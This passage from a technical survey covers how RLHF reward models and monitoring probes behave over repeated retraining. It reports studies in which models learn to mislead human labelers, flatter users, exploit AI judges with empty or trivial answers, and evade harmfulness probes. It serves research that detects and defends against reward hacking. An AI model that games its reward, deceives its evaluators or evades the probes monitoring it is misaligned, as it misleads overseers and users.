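A policy that earns reward from approval can also make labelers less accurate. Suppose two answers are equally unsupported, but a labeler needs ten seconds to find the flaw in one and ten minutes to find it in the other. The second answer is more likely to pass. If the detector learns from such labels, training the policy against it will favor hidden flaws over obvious ones, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

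In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people catch a language model's errors before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained models on reading comprehension and programming tasks, then gave people between three and ten minutes to check each output. Training made people more likely to accept the outputs but did not make the outputs more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. The trained models sometimes invented evidence or picked it selectively, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The size of the increase may not carry over to other settings, because the models were small by current standards and people had limited time, although time limits are common in paid labeling.

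OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode shows that rewarding approval can push a model in an unwanted direction, but it was not a controlled test of labelers' error rates.

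### Random errors and errors that favor the policy

Labeling errors do more lasting damage when they favor one side. Let $p$ be the true probability that an answer with a given input is supported. Suppose labelers wrongly pass a fraction $\phi$ of unsupported answers and wrongly reject a fraction $\psi$ of supported ones. The fraction they label "supported" is then

$$\tilde p = (1-\psi)\,p + \phi\,(1-p).$$

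A detector that learns $\tilde p$ and passes answers when it exceeds one half will in effect use the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{\tfrac12-\phi}{1-\phi-\psi},$$

as long as $\phi+\psi$ is below 1. If both error rates are equal and below one half, $p^*$ is exactly one half, so the boundary stays in the right place. The labels still carry less information. Near the boundary, the number of labels needed for the same precision grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2\phi)^2$. With 20% random errors, the team needs about 2.8 times as many labels.

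If labelers never reject a supported answer but pass 30% of unsupported ones, the threshold falls to 0.29, so the detector passes answers that are probably unsupported. If they pass half or more of the unsupported answers, the threshold falls to zero or below and the detector passes every answer of that kind. Collecting more labels only helps the detector learn the wrong threshold more precisely.

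Adding more labelers per answer doesn't fix an error that each of them is likely to make. If nine labelers each make an independent error 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of wrongly passing an answer with plausible but irrelevant references, the majority passes it 73% of the time.

This comparison assumes a detector flexible enough to learn $\tilde p$. If the detector is misspecified, even random labeling errors can move its boundary. If labelers make one-sided errors only on the policy's answers, and the detector can distinguish those answers from natural examples, its boundary for natural examples need not move.

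*Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of both kinds of error. People with minimal training judged images of blood cells, and their individual judgments were right about 65% of the time. Labels that averaged five judgments per image were 73.5% accurate, but an image classifier trained on those labels was 81.1% accurate on new images. Much of the error was apparently scattered enough that the classifier did not learn it.

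Averaging all the judgments, about 74 per image, raised label accuracy to only 81.6%. If each person had an independent 65% chance of being right on every image, a majority vote of 74 people would be right more than 99% of the time. So most people must have made the same mistake on many images.

Epping and colleagues also adjusted each person's judgments using 20 images with known answers, which raised the accuracy of the labels to 85.1%. Six known images were enough for most of the gain. The method corrects a person's general overconfidence and preference for one label, but it would not correct a tendency to be fooled by the policy's particular tricks, especially if the known cases did not include any.

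### Sending uncertain comparisons to an AI judge

A language model acting as judge can read long documents and apply the same instructions to thousands of answers. Strong judges are slow and expensive, so *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one only for some comparisons. A small reward model compares two answers and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which picks the better answer or labels the pair a tie.

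Xu and colleagues use this epistemic uncertainty rather than how close the predicted preference is to one half, because a judge adds little when people's preferences really are split. The rule could therefore catch a confident error on answers unlike the reward model's training examples, but it would miss a padded answer that resembles them.

They tested the method on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons that checks whether reward models can ignore differences in style.

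| Comparisons sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a policy. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the policy won 29.8% of its matchups on a benchmark of difficult requests. It won 28.5% when a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons went to the judge, and 28.1% with no judge. These gains are small, and the experiment left out the relabeling loop's refitting step, in which the reward model is retrained on the judge's verdicts. Xu and colleagues describe that step as a natural extension.

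The judge leaned toward the more polished answer. It was right on 94.0% of the easy RM-Bench comparisons, where style favors the correct answer, but on only 78.9% of the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. This was still a large improvement on the small reward model, whose accuracy fell from 87.2% to 44.9%. But the system treats every verdict other than a tie as almost certain, so a policy could gain from a polished style even when its comparisons go to the judge.

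AI judges also make mistakes that people would not. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that several judges, when comparing a response with a reference answer, would accept a lone colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:" as correct. They noticed this when a policy trained against such a judge stopped solving problems and produced only short openings of this kind. A human labeler would reject these responses, but if a judge approved them, the detector would learn to accept them.

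Changing prevalence is less of a concern if the judge receives each case in a separate prompt, because it then has no earlier cases to compare it with. Putting many cases in one prompt could bring the problem back. Retraining the judge on recent labels might also shift its threshold, though not necessarily in the way people's thresholds shift. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a changing mix of examples, and it came to favor the category that had become common, recognizing only 61% of the rare category's members. Levari and colleagues found the opposite in people, who widened a category as it became rare. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about language models.

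Several copies of one judge probably help less than several people because the copies share many of their errors, as do detectors trained on the same labels. Judges from different developers may disagree more, but they can also all favor polished answers. To make the check for the citation concept depend less on style, the judge could locate the passage in the cited document that supports each claim, and a person could confirm a sample of those passages.

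## What happens over repeated rounds of retraining

It makes sense to label what the policy writes now because the detector will score that kind of answer next. In the earlier example, strong optimization raised the share of padded, unsupported answers that scored 0.9 from 0.4% to 37%. Labeling the old answers more carefully would not correct for that change.

### The case for fresh outputs

A reward model can look accurate on answers like those it was trained on and still be of little use to a different policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models on answers from three sources: a weaker language model, a stronger one, and the model that served as the policy. All three reward models improved on held-out answers from their own source, but the two trained on answers from models other than the policy did not improve results on the downstream task.

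*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compared fresh and stale data for a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, with no separate detector. On a summarization task, training on five rounds of newly written answers gave higher win rates and rewards than making five passes over the first round's answers. A fixed reward model labeled the answers in both cases, so only their age differed.

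Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make a similar argument about simulators, learned models of an environment in which a policy can practice. A simulator could predict 99% of transitions correctly and still fail on the one that the policy learns to exploit. They reward a second policy for reaching places where the simulator is most wrong, then collect real data there. In control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Uncertainty sampling instead relies on the detector's own estimate of where it might be wrong, and that estimate may give no warning of an exploit.

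Some detectors stay reliable without fresh labels, at least for a while. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model for 100 steps against a fixed judge and checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy had not found answers that the judge overrated on average. But the run was short, and questions with definite answers leave less room for exploits than a concept like "supported by its sources".

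### Stable detectors and optimal detectors

Retraining on new labels corrects the detector for the policy that produced the answers. The policy then trains against the corrected detector and changes again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of situations where acting on a prediction changes the data that the next model learns from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

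Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of labeled examples that results from using a detector with parameters $\theta$. In the relabeling loop, it includes the answers of a policy trained against that detector. Each retraining round fits a new detector to the data that the previous one brought about:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr].$$

A detector is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same detector. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes

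$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr],$$

its loss on the data that it brings about itself. The stability test holds the data fixed and asks whether another detector would fit them better. For optimality, the data change along with the detector.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\kappa\theta X$, so a more confident prediction makes the coin more lopsided. With squared loss, refitting gives

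$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \kappa\,\theta_t ,$$

which settles at $\mu/(1-\kappa)$. The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\kappa)$.

Suppose $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.2. If $\theta$ starts at 0.2, the right value if predictions had no effect, retraining moves it to 0.24, then 0.248, and it approaches 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts a 75% chance of heads when $X=1$, which matches the actual frequency. The optimal model has $\theta\approx0.33$. It predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its overconfidence makes the coin easier to predict.

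A detector that is stable under retraining and makes no errors on its own data may still not match the original concept. Suppose a citation detector passes only answers copied word for word from a source, and the policy learns to write nothing else. Labelers agree that these answers are supported, so refitting gives no reason to change the detector. But it would reject most of the good answers that staff write in their own words.

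Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A team can check stability by refitting one detector on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. To prove that a detector is optimal, the team would have to compare it with every other detector, each on the data it would produce. Stable models can also be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. A team that stops relabeling because the detector has stopped changing therefore knows little about how good the detector is.

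### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- **Smoothness $L$:** the gradient of the loss changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters or the example.
- **Strong convexity $m$:** the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction.
- **Sensitivity $\kappa$:** moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the data by at most $\kappa d$. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that examples must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

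If $\theta_S$ is the stable point, each round then satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_S\rVert \le \frac{\kappa L}{m}\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta_S\rVert .$$

When the detector is a distance $d$ from the stable point, its data are at most $\kappa d$ from the stable data. This difference changes the gradient by at most $L\kappa d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $m$, the best-fitting parameters move by at most $L\kappa d/m$. Retraining therefore converges if $\kappa < m/L$. With a ratio $\kappa L/m$ of one half, seven rounds remove over 99% of the original distance.

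Under related assumptions, the distance between stable and optimal detectors is at most $2B\kappa/m$, where $B$ limits how fast the loss changes with the example. This distance is small when the policy barely responds to the detector.

Strong convexity is a demanding requirement, and retraining can fail to converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $L y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$ and the data respond with $y=\kappa\theta$. If $\theta$ is positive, so is $y$, and the next fit gives $\theta=-1$. That makes $y$ negative, so the following fit gives $\theta=1$. Retraining then alternates between the two values forever, however small $\kappa$ is. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights can have a strongly convex loss, but a fully fine-tuned reward model does not.

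They also simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on about 18,000 applicants, who can adjust three of their features to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features a little and oscillated when they changed them a lot. Only the smallest sensitivity they tried met the theorem's condition, so retraining can sometimes converge even when the theorem does not apply.

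The simulation used every applicant's label, but uncertainty sampling makes the training data depend on the detector in a second way, because moving the boundary changes which examples people label. Suppose the detector has one parameter, a threshold on a score that is spread evenly over the pool. Even if the policy hasn't changed, raising the threshold by 0.1 moves the query band and the newly labeled examples up by 0.1, so the sensitivity is at least 1. Convergence is guaranteed only for sensitivities below 1, because $m$ can never exceed $L$. A detector refitted only to its latest band therefore fails the condition even if the policy never responds.

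If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, though a cycle is not inevitable. Keeping some older labels fixed in the training data can restore the guarantee. If new labels make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data and the rest never change, the sensitivity falls to at most $\lambda$ times its previous value.

### Abrupt responses and cycles

Policies can respond sharply to small changes in the detector. Suppose the starting policy uses two styles equally often, and retraining the detector turns a 0.1 score advantage for the first style into a 0.1 disadvantage. Under the exponential tilt described earlier, with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy ($\beta=0.5$), the first style falls from 55% of answers to 45%. With a weak penalty ($\beta=0.02$), it falls from 99.3% to 0.7%.

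In the most extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Each refitted model predicts the previous round's outcome, which causes the opposite outcome. The predictions therefore alternate between 1 and 0 and are always wrong. A constant prediction of one half would have a squared error of only 0.25, but refitting never reaches it.

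Mixing policy-made and natural examples can remove the stable point even when each kind alone would have one. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove this in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* for people who adapt to a threshold. Some people never change their features, and the rest move exactly to the threshold if the benefit is worth the effort. This leaves a gap just below the threshold that contains only people who never adapt. If the threshold is higher than is best for them, lowering it into the gap reduces errors on them without adding errors on anyone else. The others then move down to the new threshold, and the next refit raises it again, so retraining swings between two thresholds even when nearly everyone adapts.

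The cycle depends on perfectly precise responses. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a locally stable point exists for any mixture if the population's overall response varies smoothly with the threshold. As evidence that real people respond imprecisely, they cite a field experiment in Kenya in which participants earned money if an app classified them as high earners. Even participants who knew the app's formula varied widely in how they changed their behavior.

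A language model samples its answers at random, which also smooths the response. That may be enough for a stable point to exist, but retraining can still overshoot it if the response is steep.

The earlier example of padded answers that score between 0.5 and 0.7 can cycle too. Suppose the policy writes 20% of the pool and pads its answers while the threshold is 0.5. When the threshold rises to 0.7, padded answers no longer pass, so suppose the policy goes back to writing answers like the natural ones. Each round, the team labels a random sample of the same size and chooses the threshold with the fewest errors. As before, that threshold is 0.7 if padded answers make up more than a sixth of the training labels, and 0.5 if they make up less.

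| Round | Padded share, latest labels only | New threshold | Padded share, all labels so far | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.7 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.7 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.5 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7 | 16% | 0.5 |

When retrained on only the latest labels, the detector alternates between passing every padded answer and rejecting 40% of the natural answers that are supported. Retraining on all the labels makes the threshold steadier, and it later rises to 0.7 only about once every six rounds. However, it settles at a level where padding works, so the policy keeps padding.

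Old labels are more useful to a detector that can recognize padding, because it can still learn from them that padded answers are unsupported after the policy has stopped writing them. A detector fitted only to round 2 would have no evidence against padding, so the policy could go back to it. A team can measure how quickly a policy relearns an abandoned trick.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

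Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran most of this loop with language models. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in place of human labelers, and they treated its score as the true reward. A much smaller proxy reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, was trained on these choices. The policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every configuration.

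In the first round, the policy's true reward fell below zero once its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at that divergence. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained less after the third, and the policy still exploited the proxy to some extent after the fourth.

The averages showed only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues also put the proxy and true rewards on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again as the policy got further from its starting point, and they separated fastest in the first round.

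Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest comparisons or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. By the fourth round, the full set contained 4,000 comparisons and the other two contained 1,000 each. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest comparisons, so most of the full set's advantage probably came from having more data. The full set also kept 1,000 comparisons between answers that the policy wrote before any optimization. These predated the policy's exploits and made up a quarter of the full set in the fourth round, while the latest comparisons included none of them.

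*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that updating a reward model with a mix of old and new data led to a better policy than using either alone. The old data were preference data from the first iteration, and the new data compared versions of the policy. Using only the new data also made the reward model itself slightly worse.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by resetting the policy to its original state before training it against the new proxy. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it exploited the proxy in the second round and could not recover, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When they started from a blend of old and new weights, results improved steadily, but the worst runs did not recover.

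The reset also brings the experiment closer to the theory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the basic theory assumes the environment has no memory, so it reacts to each model as if it were the first. A policy roughly satisfies this assumption if it is reset each round, but not if it keeps behavior it learned in earlier rounds.

Wolf and colleagues note that even a fresh policy can change a lot after a small change in the reward model, so the convergence theorem does not generally apply. They still report steady improvement with resets and accumulated data, both of which should dampen cycles, but their four rounds are too few to rule out cycles later on.

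The experiment included an optimized policy and repeated refitting, but its labeler applied the same standard in every round, which people or models labeling real borderline cases might not do. The labeler also labeled every pair, with no uncertainty sampling. The evaluation measured how well the proxy reward agreed with the true reward on the policy's own answers, but not whether the proxy got better or worse at judging answers that no policy had optimized.

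### Probes refitted on the same texts

A probe, which classifies text using the policy's internal activations, can fail even when the labeled texts still represent the concept well. Training the policy changes the activations that the same text produces, so a probe fitted before that training may misclassify it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this by training language models to lower their scores on harmfulness probes.

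The experiment used two models that readily complied with harmful requests: Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behavior removed. The probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts from an existing dataset. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered new prompts, the probes scored its activations, and training adjusted the model to lower those scores. One group of probes stayed frozen, while another was updated after every step using the same 1,500 texts and labels but with activations from the current model.

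The models quickly evaded the frozen probes. The training loss fell to zero, but a separate measure of harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless texts had both shifted toward the harmless side, so harmful texts crossed the fixed boundary but were still distinguishable from harmless ones. The loss reached zero only when activations were past the boundary by a set margin, so successful evasions were confident errors that a narrow query band around the boundary would miss.

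The updated probes kept working, and harmful compliance fell substantially. As the model changed, the updates turned the probes' direction by up to about 90 degrees. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it extends in one direction, so after a 90-degree turn the new direction has no overlap with the original. Discarding the probe and fitting a new one after each step gave similar results.

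Harmfulness also remained easy to read from the activations. On held-out texts, new linear probes had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for models trained against updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Results were about the same for models trained against frozen probes, so new probes could still detect harmfulness in models that had evaded the probe used in training.

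Models that complied less with harmful requests did not always give good answers. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models trained against updated probes. When asked how to make a bomb, one of these models gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other responses were garbled. In a similar honesty experiment with Qwen3-14B, the answers stayed coherent, and the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe.

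The model was trained using activations from its own answers, but the probes were always trained on the same 1,500 texts, which people had labeled beforehand, so none of the labels came from the policy's borderline outputs. The study therefore supports refitting on fixed labels but does not show what would happen if the labels came from the query band. Its tests of whether the concept was still readable also used held-out texts and, for the training prompts, answers from the original model rather than the trained one.

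The method does not carry over directly to a separate reward model that reads text. An old text is the same input to that model however much the policy changes, so refitting on the same labels would give roughly the same detector. The model needs examples of a new kind of padding to learn to detect it.

### Whether the query rule still matters

When the policy supplies the pool, choosing carefully among its outputs may add little. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh and colleagues compared random selection with the active rule described earlier, which favors pairs with a large difference in implied reward. The policy generated new candidates throughout 625 training steps, a fixed judge labeled the selected pairs, and the policy trained directly on them.

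The comparison covered several tasks, with three random seeds per setting. For harmlessness, it paired each of four judges with each of three policies. Four of those twelve combinations show the range of results. Win rates are measured against the policy before this training, and capability is the change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
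|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

Active selection helped most with Gemma-2B, where some random-selection runs collapsed, and the benefit mostly disappeared with stronger models. Oh and colleagues interpret this as a stabilizing effect on fragile models. They suggest that a policy's current outputs are already informative enough for random selection to work well.

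In one Gemma-2B run against the Beaver judge, the answers got shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty, while the win rate according to that judge rose above 70%. No query rule could correct such an error, because the judge that rewarded empty answers also supplied the labels.

These results suggest that the source of the pool matters more than the query rule for improving a policy. Wolf and colleagues made large gains by collecting new outputs each round and labeling all of them. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, reward models trained on the wrong model's answers failed despite improving on their own data. The evidence is weaker on how well a detector learns the concept, because Oh and colleagues did not retrain a separate detector, query near-ties or test a detector on natural examples.

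The query rule can still matter a lot in some pools. In a mixed pool, uncertainty sampling can greatly raise the policy's share of the labels. When the policy supplies the entire pool and optimizes the raw score, random selection finds successful exploits that uncertainty sampling misses. That pool contains no natural examples, so under either rule the team would have to add some separately, for instance by keeping an anchor set of labels from before optimization.

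## How to test whether the detector's concept has moved

After a few retraining rounds, the detector will probably judge the current policy's answers well, because it has trained on labels for similar answers. This would happen whether relabeling had corrected the detector or shifted its concept. Relabeling is a *correction* when it changes verdicts that were wrong under the concept's original wording, and *drift* when it changes verdicts that were right under that wording. A test set drawn only from the current policy's answers may include none of the cases that drift affects.

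In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on a policy's outputs, and it got better at judging those outputs but worse elsewhere. The detector was a linear probe, fitted to the activations of a frozen vision-language model and used to pick the best of 16 captions for an image. They retrained it on 3,462 pairs of the captioning model's outputs, where one output in each pair had passed an automatic check and the other had failed. When the retrained probe picked the captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the model's default captions. Earlier probes, trained on artificially edited captions, had not produced this improvement. But on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons between other models' answers, the retrained probe scored 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier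 probes.

Part of that drop is due to subject matter, since 70% of the new pairs came from question answering and the probe got better at math. The experiment also did not use uncertainty sampling, and no policy was trained against the probe in this comparison. The experiment still shows that testing only on a policy's own outputs can miss losses elsewhere.

Testing only on other examples can mislead in the opposite direction. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy relative to a particular distribution of answer pairs, and warns that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the policy writes very different answers. A team therefore needs several tests. It can train a new policy against the frozen detector, score the detector on answers from policies it never trained against, and compare the old and new detectors on natural examples.

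The table gives the results to expect for four detectors based on the earlier citation examples. All four judge the current policy's answers correctly.

| What the detector learned | New policy trained on it | Other policies' answers | Natural answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant references don't count as support | Writes supported answers | Judges them correctly | Judges them correctly |
| The policy's style means "unsupported" | Pads its answers in another style | Passes padded answers | Rejects supported answers in that style |
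| Answers need a higher score to pass | Writes supported answers | Rejects some supported answers | Rejects some supported answers |
| Only word-for-word copying counts as support | Copies from its sources | Rejects paraphrases | Rejects paraphrases |

Only the first detector is purely a correction. Training a new policy would reveal the problem with the second but not the third or fourth, because a detector that is too strict can still lead a policy to write good answers.

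### Training a new policy on the frozen detector

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied reward functions that learn from comparisons while a policy trains against them. They then froze the reward function, trained a new, randomly initialized policy on it, and measured that policy's true reward. They call this *relearning*. Earlier work had mostly reported how well the original policy behaved, which does not show whether a new policy could learn the same behavior from the reward function.

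Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its speed and effort. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds, with simulated labels based on the true reward. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. They ran reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five new policies on each learned reward function.

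More training raised the original policy's true reward but lowered that of the new policies. In an example 8-million-step run, most of the labeled clips had high true reward, while the clips from a 1-million-step run covered the range of true reward more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward function overfitted to good running and poorly guided a policy that could not yet run.

The pairs for labeling were chosen uniformly at random, so query selection cannot explain the trend, and changing the pool was enough to produce it. Uncertainty sampling might have made the problem worse by selecting near-ties between good runs, or reduced it by selecting the few remaining clips of poor running.

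In a small grid world, however, where the policy and its values fit in a table, longer training did not significantly harm the new policies. The researchers suggest that the original policy in such a simple setting either finds the best behavior or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline. But after about 400,000 steps, the learned reward moved further from the true one on a measure that ignores scale and other differences that don't affect the best policy. Successful relearning therefore doesn't prove that a reward function has stayed the same.

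In another grid world, with two rooms joined by a doorway, the original policy stayed mostly in one room, and the reward function had little data about the other. New policies trained on a single reward network performed inconsistently, and some earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policy performed about equally well with one network or five, so its results did not reveal the difference.

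*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more encouraging results with a different way of collecting labels. The method starts from a flawed, human-written reward function. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding average speed led autonomous cars to block an on-ramp so that other cars could not merge. The method compares the current policy's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy and learns a correction to add to the original reward. It also penalizes corrections on pairs that the original reward had already ranked correctly.

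Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. With as much training as during the repair, the new policies were near-optimal in all three tasks. Longer training gave the same or better results for traffic and the pandemic, but performance on insulin dosing eventually got worse. The test used three random seeds and simulated preferences. The researchers retrained policies only on rewards from their own method, so it is unclear whether the comparisons with a reference policy made those rewards more robust.

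Insulin dosing may have deteriorated because the policy trained for longer and found confident errors that the reward contained from the beginning, rather than because of drift. To distinguish these explanations, a team could train one set of new policies on the old detector and another on the new detector, for the same number of steps. If both sets fail in the same way, retraining the detector probably did not cause the problem. Small changes in a reward can produce very different policies, so the comparison needs several random seeds.

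The test also demands less of the detector when the policy is a language model, because a new policy starts from a pretrained model that already writes fluent answers and the detector doesn't have to guide it there from random text. Wolf and colleagues came close to relearning by resetting the policy to its original state in each round. A stricter version would use a different base model, which might find exploits that the original policy rarely samples. In either version, people have to label a random sample of the new policy's answers, because a high score from the detector under test can't show whether its concept has moved.

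### Scoring answers from other policies

A team can also check for specialization without training a policy on its own detector. The team collects answers from other policies, labels them, and compares the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the current policy's answers.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, report such a comparison for detectors of accounts in coordinated influence campaigns. They alternated between training detectors and training simulated agents from three families with different starting policies. A detector trained against one family missed 31% of newly trained agents from that family, but 64% and 41% of those from the other two. A detector trained only on archived accounts missed 81% of the first family, compared with 78% and 52% of the other two, so the first family was not simply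 easier to catch.

The specialized detectors also did slightly worse on archived real accounts. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.85 and 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the detector trained only on the archive. The loss of 0.02 to 0.05 is probably not just noise, because the standard deviation between training runs was about 0.02.

For the citation detector, the other answers could come from policies with different base models or policies trained against a different detector. Saved versions of the current policy are easier to use but likely to share its tendencies. None of these answers should have appeared in the detector's training data.

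Comparing the old and new detectors on the same answers makes the result easier to interpret. If retraining helped with the current policy's padding but not with padding by other policies, the detector has probably learned something specific to the current policy, such as its style. If retraining helped with all of them, the correction is broader, but the detector might still have learned a feature that machine-written answers share. It could then misjudge staff who write in a similar way, and only testing on natural answers can show whether it does.

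### Comparing the old and new detectors on natural answers

The most direct test of drift is to give the old and new detectors the same random sample of natural answers, which people have labeled under the original wording. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), on updating classifiers without introducing new errors, calls a case a *negative flip* if the old model was right and the new one is wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The negative flip rate over $N$ cases is

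$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and the other two symbols are the detectors' verdicts. Positive flips correspond to corrections and negative flips to drift, provided that the labels are right.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in which answers the detector gets wrong. Suppose the old and new detectors are each right on 900 of the same 1,000 staff answers, but the new one gets 50 wrong that the old one got right (negative flips) and 50 right that the old one got wrong (positive flips). If 40 of the negative flips are supported answers that open with a summary and end with a list of references, the new detector has probably learned to reject the policy's style.

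The team should report results separately for each source. In the earlier threshold example, retraining made the detector more accurate on the whole pool but less accurate on natural answers. Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar difference between results on adversarial tests and on other tests, so an average over both would depend mostly on how many of each it included.

Results by type of question help for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained two probes on different parts of the same set of edited captions, and the probes scored nearly the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%). On another, the first probe scored 72.0% at judging hallucinations and 63.4% at judging reasoning, while the second probe scored 78.4% and 56.8%.

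The audit also depends on the labelers' standards. If weeks of borderline cases have led labelers to count more answers as "supported", and the detector has learned from their labels, their new labels will make its drift look like correction. To check for this, the team can mix in some answers that people labeled before the first round and count how many verdicts change. It should also hide each answer's source and the detectors' scores from the labelers.

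A detector that still rewards padding could do very well on natural answers, because those answers may contain almost no padding. A good result on them therefore does not show that the detector is robust to the policy.

### How many labels the comparison needs

For a rare concept, a random sample contains few of the cases that matter. Suppose 1% of the posts on a forum contain hate speech, and retraining has raised the share of hateful posts that the detector misses from 10% to 20%. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing this, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of cases when both models judge the same ones:

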